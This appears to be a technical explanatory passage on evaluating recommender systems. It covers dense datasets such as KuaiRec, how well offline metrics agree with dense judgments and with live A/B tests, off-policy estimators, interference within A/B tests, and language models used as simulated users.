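Random insertions still leave most of a user's opinions unknown. In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to fill in a whole matrix. From two months of Kuaishou's records in 2020, they chose users and videos so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. For 15 days, Kuaishou then inserted the missing videos into those users' feeds. The resulting matrix covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and is 99.6% full, with the remaining cells empty because some users had blocked certain video creators. For training, the dataset also includes a larger matrix of 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, which is 16.3% full and leaves out every pair in the small one.

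They concede that choosing videos this way favours popular ones. They also compared the users and videos with those across the whole platform, using six traits for each, such as age and location, and found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the sample is typical, because two of the six user traits came close to the significance threshold and none measured how much people watch, even though users had to watch a lot to be included.

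Researchers can hide part of a full matrix to see how the missing cells affect a test. Gao and colleagues kept between 10% and 90% of the cells, choosing them uniformly, favouring popular videos, or favouring videos that many people like. They compared eight conversational recommenders, which may ask a user about a topic such as sport before suggesting videos. A program simulated the user and based its answers on the visible cells.

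When each conversation had a single right answer, uniform sampling preserved the order of the eight methods at every density, but selective sampling did not. A method that always recommends popular videos scored well on the sample that favoured popular videos when few cells were visible, and its score fell as more cells became visible.

The ranking of the methods changed with density, even under uniform sampling, when any of the user's favourite videos counted as a right answer. This setup is more realistic. The simulated user says yes to a question about sport if at least one known favourite is a sports video. When few favourites are known, the simulated user answers no to most questions, so methods that ask many questions look worse than they are. A uniform sample therefore gives a fair estimate of an average over separate user-video pairs, but not necessarily of a score that depends on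 all of a user's favourites.

Filling the gaps with a model's predictions helped only in some cases. With the gaps filled, one method, CRM, had the wrong place in the success-rate ranking on none of the nine uniform samples, down from five. A method that recommends at random had the wrong place on eight samples, up from three.

### Ordinary tests against dense ones

Simulations can show whether an ordinary held-out test picks the right recommender, but only under assumptions about users. In the version of Tian and Ekstrand's simulations that best fitted MovieLens, the test usually ranked a perfect recommender above a list of the most popular films. In another version, where people's tastes for different films were unrelated and people mostly came across popular ones, the test never did so on any of four measures in 100 runs. That version matched the real data less well, but the difference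 shows how much the answer depends on facts about users that a log does not contain.

Parajuli and colleagues used real feedback instead of simulated tastes. They trained recommenders on ordinary data and ranked them twice, once on ordinary held-out tests and once on a dense set of responses, collected by asking people about, or showing them, far more items than a log would cover. Kendall's tau between the two rankings measures how well the ordinary test substitutes for the dense one. They used 45 models with several training settings, which gave 97 configurations for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec.

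The dense MovieLens data come from *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, which borrows a method called pooling from research on search engines. The researchers ran 22 recommenders for each participant and merged their top recommendations. They then showed the participant details of each film, such as a poster and a plot summary, and asked how much they wanted to watch it. The 51 people who finished gave 31,236 judgments, taking about 20 seconds for each. The recommender that suggested the most popular films ranked in the middle of the 22 on an ordinary random split but near the bottom on these judgments.

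For the ordinary MovieLens test, Parajuli and colleagues split the log at a single date and varied the candidates, the list length and the minimum rating that counted as relevant. Their main dense target was NDCG for the top ten, counting films as relevant if participants were very interested in watching them. The table shows tau for ordinary tests that counted ratings of 3 or more as relevant and scored the top 100.

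| Candidates in the ordinary test | Agreement with the dense top 10 | Agreement with the dense top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 films drawn uniformly | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 films drawn by popularity | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The highest values any ordinary test reached for these two targets were 0.29 and 0.43. A tau of 0.29 means that about 35% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. Drawing candidates by popularity was best for the top ten and worst for the top 100, but the margins of error are about ±0.15, so the small differences in the first column mean little.

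The ordinary tests also misranked the best models. BiasedSVD, a matrix factorisation model trained on star ratings, did best on the dense data, with an NDCG of 0.323. It ranked no higher than 23rd on any ordinary test, and 40th on the one that agreed best with the main dense target. That test ranked fsSLIM, a model that learns which films go together, first. On the dense data fsSLIM came third, with 0.242, so a developer relying on that test would have picked a good model but lost a quarter of the best available score.

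On KuaiRec, the two kinds of test tended to rank models in opposite orders. The researchers compared 27 ordinary test designs with six dense targets, and every Kendall's tau was negative, from $-0.17$ to $-0.59$, which means the ordinary tests reversed the order of 58% to 80% of model pairs. The five best configurations on the dense data ranked between 17th and 28th even on the ordinary tests that favoured them most.

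Parajuli and colleagues suggest several possible causes, which they did not test separately. Models built for ratings had to treat watch ratios as ratings, the KuaiRec test ignored the order of events, and the data have fewer users. The way Gao and colleagues built the data may also matter. The training matrix leaves out every pair in the small one, so it has no record of the 1,411 users watching any of the 3,327 videos in the dense test. A model that learns from what people watch could therefore predict that these users have little interest in those videos. This mistake would raise its score on the ordinary test, because that test's held-out pairs come from the same matrix.

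The dense KuaiRec ranking may not measure personalisation well either. One of its top three models ranks videos by their average watch ratio, so every user gets the same order. Its NDCG was 0.654, against 0.672 for the best model.

The MovieLens reference also has weaknesses. The 51 judges were experienced users, typically on the site for about five years, and four-fifths of them were men. They said what they would like to watch, which may differ from what they would enjoy. Pooling also leaves out any film that none of the 22 recommenders ranked near the top, so a new model gets no credit for finding one. Parajuli and colleagues add that pooling and the removal of rarely rated films may have inflated the MovieLens agreement, because both favour popular films. The low values of tau therefore show that two imperfect measures disagree, but not how much of the disagreement comes from flaws in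 the ordinary test.

### Users meet only the top of the list

A more basic problem with a uniform sample is that it consists mostly of items that no sensible recommender would show. A model can do well on the sample by telling poor items from mediocre ones, even though users see only the few items at the top of a list. Collecting more uniform data reduces this problem only slowly.

Researchers commonly rank only the random items in a user's test set and calculate recall@5 on that short list. As with sampled negatives, an item near the top of the short list can be far down the ranking of the full catalogue. With ten random songs out of 1,000, as in Yahoo! R3, the top five of the sample correspond roughly to the top 500 of the catalogue. In *Debias Can Be Unreliable*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on KuaiRec, where they could compute the true scores.

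The researchers trained many versions of one model and compared recall on random samples with recall on the full matrix. The correlation was above 0.9 for full lists of more than 100 videos, but below 0.6 for lists of fewer than ten, which are closer to what users see.

Their remedy is to rank the whole catalogue, then compute the share of the random items the user liked that falls in the top $K$. This is right on average for the same reason that held-out recall is right when liked items are missing at random. The table shows both scores on KuaiRec for five training methods. DNS trains a model using the unwatched items that the model ranks highly as negative examples, and AutoDebias learns its correction from a small set of random data.

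| Method | Recall@5 within the random sample | True recall@5 | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.486 | 0.0257 | 0.0267 |
| IPS | 0.489 | 0.0266 | 0.0273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.485 | 0.0262 | 0.0267 |
| AutoDebias | 0.518 | 0.0317 | 0.0323 |
| DNS | 0.529 | 0.0237 | 0.0245 |

DNS had the best score within the random sample but the worst true recall. The corrected estimates were all within 0.001 of the true values. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) already ranks all candidates before computing recall on random or complete test data, though for KuaiRec it restricts the candidates to the 3,327 fully observed videos.

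Random insertion removes the bias but leaves few useful observations. Because KuaiRand's random insertions ignore the model's ranking, only ten in every 7,583 should fall in a given model's top ten for the user who saw the video, or about 1,560 of the 1.19 million. Two good recommenders whose lists largely overlap would differ on even fewer insertions, and the comparison would depend on those alone.

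Uniform data are therefore useful for estimating a model's average rating error over the whole pool, how inflated a log's averages are, or how likely each rating value is to enter the log. Choosing between two strong recommenders requires more observations near the top of the list, which a service can collect more efficiently by randomising among promising items and recording each item's probability of being shown. A complete matrix also covers the top of the list, but only for the users and items that researchers could include.

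Random insertions also don't show how people respond to a new recommender as a whole. Each one records a response to a single randomly chosen video in a feed that the old system otherwise filled. To learn whether people would watch more or come back more often if the new system chose every video, a service has to let the new system choose every video for some users.

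## How well offline results have predicted live experiments

An A/B test lets a new system choose every item for some users, so its result is the usual standard for judging an offline score. Published comparisons of the two are scarce, partly because every model in a live test takes a share of the service's traffic. In the earliest comparisons, offline scores predicted live results poorly.

### Early reversals

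On the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch, recommending the most popular stories performed best offline but worst live (Garcin, Faltings and colleagues, 2014, *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*). Recommenders that profiled visitors in real time raised the click-through rate by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long.

Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) explain the reversal in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*. A popular story is an accurate prediction because many people read it, but recommending it has little effect if they have already seen it elsewhere. Suppose 300 of 1,000 visitors read the main story from the front page whatever the site recommends, and 10 find a feature article on their own. In a log of their reading, a recommender that always picks the main story scores 30 times as high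 as one that always picks the feature. In a live test, perhaps 20 of the remaining visitors would click a link to the main story, while 60 visitors would click the feature once they saw it. The log from swissinfo.ch recorded browsing without a recommender, so a feedback loop can't explain why the offline test failed there.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Offline and Online Evaluations*, Beel, Genzmehr and colleagues (2013) also found that offline and online results often contradicted each other for a recommender of research papers. Stella, Rossetti and Zanker (2016), in *Contrasting offline and online results when evaluating recommendation algorithms*, ran both evaluations with the same participants, and the offline ranking of the algorithms clearly contradicted the online one. Differences between the people in the log and the people in the live study therefore can't be the cause of this contradiction.

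Maksai and colleagues also compared 17 offline measures to see which correlate with live clicks. These included measures of accuracy, diversity and serendipity (whether suggestions are both unexpected and useful). Diversity and serendipity were about as informative as accuracy for predicting one recommender's click-through rate in ten-minute intervals. However, measures that correlate with one algorithm's clicks over time may not distinguish good algorithms from bad ones.

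### Choosing among live models

*Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) tested whether the recommender that performs best offline also performs best live. The researchers ran five versions of a nearest-neighbour recommender on each of five services: a liquor shop, a pet store, a fashion shop, a wholesaler and a video streaming service. Each user saw recommendations from only one version. After 18 days, the researchers checked how often the version with the highest recall also had the highest click-through rate.

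Standard recall, computed by hiding one interaction at a time and predicting it from all the user's others, identified the live winner 12.86% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The best alternative predicted each interaction only from the user's earlier ones and gave popular items less weight, so that an item ten times as popular counted about half as much. It identified the winner 34.29% of the time. Stronger penalties for popularity did not always help.

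These percentages match 9 and 24 successes out of 70 (five services times 14 list lengths). But there were only five live winners to predict, and the researchers used the same five to choose the best of 21 penalty values. On two of the services, each version had only 6,000 to 7,000 users, so even the live winner is somewhat uncertain. The live measure also counted a recommendation as a success if the user interacted with a recommended item within ten minutes, even if they found it another way.

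A live test at ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, reversed an offline ranking of three models. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The models were Mult-DAE, a neural network; ALS, a form of matrix factorisation; and ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has watched. The researchers split the log at one date for the offline evaluation, which avoided training on future data. They then ran the models for two weeks in a test with 109,318 users, some of whom saw random or editorial picks instead.

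| | NDCG@10, offline | Recall@10, offline | Click-through rate, live | Share of a video watched, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mult-DAE | 0.099 | 0.122 | 3.60% | 44.7% |
| ALS | 0.095 | 0.121 | 3.60% | 45.3% |
| ItemKNN | 0.094 | 0.112 | 3.87% | 49.7% |

The differences in click-through rate between these three models were not statistically significant, but users watched significantly more of the videos that ItemKNN recommended. The offline scores measured which videos people would play, not how long they would watch. In the live test, all three models had about three times the click-through rate of an editor's list (1.20%), so the benefit of personalised recommendations was easy to detect. The offline scores were wrong about a difference of about 5% between good models.

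Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, looked for offline measures that track particular business goals at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable setting for how much weight it gives to predicting clicks versus orders. Five randomly chosen groups of users then received recommendations, each group with a different setting, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks.

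Groups whose setting had 1% higher recall@20 on the test set clicked about 0.9% more, but were about 0.2% less likely to buy what they clicked on. A different measure, the share of clicked test items in the top 20 that users went on to order, predicted purchases after a click. Recall multiplied by this share predicted the number of units sold.

A developer who knew only the recall would therefore have been right about clicks and wrong about purchases per click. Despite the 26.5 million impressions, the evidence is narrow, because there were only five different offline scores, all from one model. It shows that recall tracked clicks as the shop changed one setting, but it is weak evidence about whether recall would rank different kinds of model correctly.

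### Weighted estimates against 39 past A/B tests

*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) compared off-policy estimates with the results of 39 past A/B tests at the advertising company Criteo, covering hundreds of billions of recommendations. The comparison was possible because Criteo had stored the logging probabilities of its recommendations. For each test, the researchers used only the old system's log to estimate how much the new system would change clicks, then compared that estimate with the change measured in the test.

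The Criteo researchers left out unclipped IPS because its margin of error was too wide for any decision. Clipping was also difficult, since Criteo recommends ranked lists and the weights can be enormous. In one test, detecting a 1% change required a cap below about 100 to limit the noise but above $10^{23}$ to guarantee a small bias. The researchers set the cap at 100 and tried to compensate for the weight it removed.

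Self-normalising, as in SNIPS, makes up for the weight lost to the cap by scaling up the whole log. This can go wrong when the cap affects some users more than others. In the researchers' example, 10% of customers are registered. A new policy raises the average outcome for registered customers from 10 to 12 and leaves it at 1 for everyone else, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If the cap removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, scaling up the whole log gives an estimate of 1.8, which makes the new policy look worse than the old one. Scaling up each group separately gives the correct 2.1.

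| How the estimate makes up for clipped weights | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | -0.15 | 28% | 64% |
| Scales up the whole log | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Scales up groups of similar visits | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Scales up each visit separately | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

Clipping alone always underestimated the new system, so it missed most of the real improvements. The margins of error on the correlations are wide, from ±0.13 for the last row to ±0.35 for the first. Gilotte and colleagues consider a missed improvement much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement may never get one. By that standard, the last method is a useful filter. It cannot replace the live test, because its correlation of 0.49 explains only about a quarter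 of the variation in live results, and 44% of the improvements it predicted did not appear.

### When DCG estimates clicks

A service that always shows the same ranking has no list probabilities to use as weights, but it can still use the chance that a user looks at each position. Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko (2023), in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric*, show that DCG is then an estimate of live clicks. If $q_k$ is the chance that a user views position $k$, and a new ranker moves a logged item from position $k$ to position $k'$, each click on the item counts

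$$\frac{q_{k'}}{q_k}$$

times. As before, dividing by $q_k$ corrects for the old position. Multiplying by $q_{k'}$ applies the discount for the new one. In the earlier example of three songs, song A had 300 clicks in first place, song B had 200 in third and song C had 60 in tenth, with $q_k=1/k$. For a ranker that swaps A and B, the estimate is $300\times\frac13+200\times 3+60=760$ clicks, compared with 560 in the log.

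The estimate is right on average if users follow the position-based click model described earlier and the old system gave some exposure to everything the new one would show. A user's response to an item also must not depend on the rest of the list or on what the service showed in other sessions.

Most researchers instead calculate DCG from logged clicks that they have not corrected for position. They also use the standard discount, which gives the tenth position 29% of the weight of the first, regardless of how users behave.

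Normalising can also reverse the order of two recommenders, so that NDCG prefers one and DCG the other. In an example adapted from Jeunen and colleagues, a service shows one item per visit. On one visit, item A would get 1 like and item B none. On another, A would get 1 and B 2.5. Always showing B gets an average of 1.25 likes per visit and always showing A gets 1, so B is the better choice. But NDCG divides each visit's score by the best possible score for that visit, so A averages 0.7 and B 0.5.

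The researchers compared these measures with a week-long experiment on a short-video platform with over 40 million users. They calculated the average live response per session and the offline estimate for each day, then correlated the two series. For explicit signals such as likes in the main feed, the new ranker's corrected DCG had a correlation of 0.91 with the live result, compared with 0.86 for ordinary DCG and $-0.80$ for NDCG. For implicit signals such as watching a video to the end, the corrected DCG had a correlation of only 0.17, which could easily be chance. The estimate assumes that how long users watch a video doesn't depend on what else was in the list, but it does, because users leave the main feed when they open a video.

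Correlations across the days of a week do not test whether a measure picks the better of two models. NDCG's negative correlation may only mean that on days with long sessions and many likes, the ranking was further from perfect. Jeunen and colleagues therefore also checked 20 live improvements, from five days and four types of response. Every measure, including NDCG, correctly estimated that the new system was better, and DCG detected the improvements with more confidence over a wide range of clipping limits. But the new system really was better in all 20 cases, so a measure that always rated it higher would also have been right every time.

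### Simulations without selection bias

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) studied the same question with simulated services in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* They gave eleven recommenders the same ratings of randomly drawn items, scored each on held-out ratings, and then let each run its own service, retraining as it went. They measured live success by the average rating of the items it recommended. Because the offline data were a uniform sample, the experiment removed selection bias and isolated the other problem Parajuli and colleagues identify with offline tests, that such tests miss what happens after deployment.

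Across all six simulated environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to do better live. The gains tapered off, however, so that a large improvement in NDCG among the best models brought only a small rise in ratings. The exceptions had several causes:

- Recommendations changed tastes. In an environment where people came to like what they saw often, recommending the items with the highest average rating did much better live than choosing at random, though the two had nearly the same NDCG offline.
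- Some models needed their own data. AutoRec, a neural network, was barely better than random at first but soon matched the best models once it could learn from responses to its own recommendations.
- The amount of data mattered. A matrix factorisation method called Bayes MF was among the best with 100,000 starting ratings, but with 1,000 it ended up behind a simpler version.
- Prediction error measured the wrong skill. One model had a higher error than two others but recommended equally good items, because a model can find someone's favourites without predicting every rating well.

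Random data and users who follow simple rules are favourable conditions for offline tests. The results suggest that offline scores can separate good recommenders from poor ones when selection is not a problem, but that small differences between good ones may mean little.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Offline results sometimes failed to predict live ones because they measured the wrong outcome. ARD's offline scores did not include viewing time, and tests on swissinfo.ch's log gave credit for predicting what people would have read anyway. Selection probably contributed to the failures on the services Kasalický and colleagues studied, since giving popular items less weight helped.

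The offline test also scores a model's raw output, which often differs from what users see. ARD removed videos that people had already watched and news older than 48 hours, and it replaced later episodes of a series with the first one. A model that gained its offline lead by predicting later episodes would lose that lead in a live test. Jeunen and colleagues mention similar rules on their platform as a reason to compare trends instead of exact values.

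Many comparisons include too few tests to show whether offline results predict live ones. With five models, the correlation between offline and live results has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.32 for 39 tests. Noise in the live results also lowers the correlation. If half of the variation in measured live changes is noise, even a perfect offline estimate would have a correlation of only 0.71. Companies usually run live tests only on models that did well offline, and these models have similar scores and are hard to rank. An offline test may therefore be good at rejecting bad models but look useless for comparing the rest.

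### When the live test is wrong

An A/B test can give a noisier estimate of the difference between two recommenders than an offline evaluation does, according to *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026). Two offline estimates from the same log share much of their random error, and the shared error cancels when you subtract one estimate from the other. The two groups in an A/B test contain different users, so their errors do not cancel.

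Suppose two recommenders show the same item in 90% of cases, users click on about 5% of impressions, and the new recommender's click rate is 0.1 points higher. With 100,000 impressions each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.097 points, and the worse recommender gets the higher click rate about 15% of the time. Most of that noise comes from impressions on which the recommenders agree. If the service records what the other recommender would have shown, it can compare only the impressions on which they differ, which reduces the standard error to about 0.031 points and makes a wrong choice very unlikely. The 2026 paper proposes a more general method, which uses shared data to estimate the difference between each recommender and a hypothetical algorithm halfway between them.

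More users would reduce this noise but would not remove the error that arises when both recommenders learn from the same log. Jeunen (2023) points out in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* that the versions in an A/B test usually train on pooled data, so each can affect the other. In the earlier two-item example, an unlucky start led the service to show only item A, which had a click rate of 10%, although item B would have had 12%. Suppose the service tests a new recommender that shows B again. The responses go into the shared log, and the old recommender retrains on them and also switches to B. Both halves of the test then have a click rate of 12%, so the test shows no benefit even though the change raised clicks by a fifth.

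*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) compares several remedies. Freezing both models during the test stops the interference, but the test then cannot measure how well each version learns. Training each model only on its own users' data also works, but having less data makes the models worse and the results noisier. Splitting the data this way is hard to sustain on platforms that run thousands of experiments a day. The paper proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting it differently when training each model.

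Even with separate training data, a small test takes place in a world that has adapted to the old system. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), of the game platform Roblox, define the resulting error as

$$\text{Bias}(\rho)=\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)-\tau^{*}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)$ is the difference the test measures when a share $\rho$ of users has the new system. The target $\tau^{*}$ is the difference between a platform that runs entirely on the new system, after everyone has adjusted to it, and one that runs entirely on the old. A new system that favours multiplayer games, for instance, may do badly with 1% of users because they find too few other players. Creators also have little reason to change what they make for a system that reaches so few people.

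Zheng and Zhao report that, in both phases of its rollout, a redesign of thumbnail images had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect after launch. They suggest that creators adapted their images to the new format. Changes to the ranking formula also had larger effects after launch than before. Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes, and two examples chosen to illustrate the bias can't show how common it is. Tests before launch could also overestimate an effect if users click on an unfamiliar design out of curiosity.

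They recommend training each version on its own data with equal traffic, although this is expensive. A cheaper option is to increase the new system's share in stages up to half of all users and see whether the measured effect grows. After launch, the company can check which items gained exposure and whether users' satisfaction with them changed. If the bias favours the old system, as Zheng and Zhao expect, an offline test on the old system's log and a small A/B test may both underrate the new system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

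### Language models as stand-in users

Since about 2023, researchers have tried replacing live users with language models that simulate them. Simulated users are cheap, and bad recommendations do not harm them. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes the usual design, in which the model receives a profile built from a real person's past interactions and a memory of what it has seen, and responds to recommendations. A/B Agent, from *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026), also processes images on an imitation of a platform's interface and simulates increasing fatigue during a session.

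*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model more narrowly, as a judge. For each user and each pair of recommenders, the model reads the user's history and both lists, then predicts which list the user would prefer or declares a tie. The paper proposes using these judgments to choose which candidates to test live, not to replace live tests. The method assumes that people prefer lists that resemble what they liked before. That assumption would have been risky on swissinfo.ch, where news readers often want something entirely new.

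The main open question is whether such simulated users behave like real ones. *SR-Agent* (2026) cites an evaluation that found systematic differences between language-model users and people on tasks such as choosing items, stating preferences and giving feedback. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) notes that many simulators follow scripted interactions, which limits how varied their behaviour can be. The evidence for A/B Agent comes from experiments in its own sandbox and from using its responses as extra training data. A more convincing check, following Gilotte and colleagues, would ask simulated users to choose between the two versions in several dozen finished A/B tests that the language model could not have read about, and report how often they pick the version that real users preferred.
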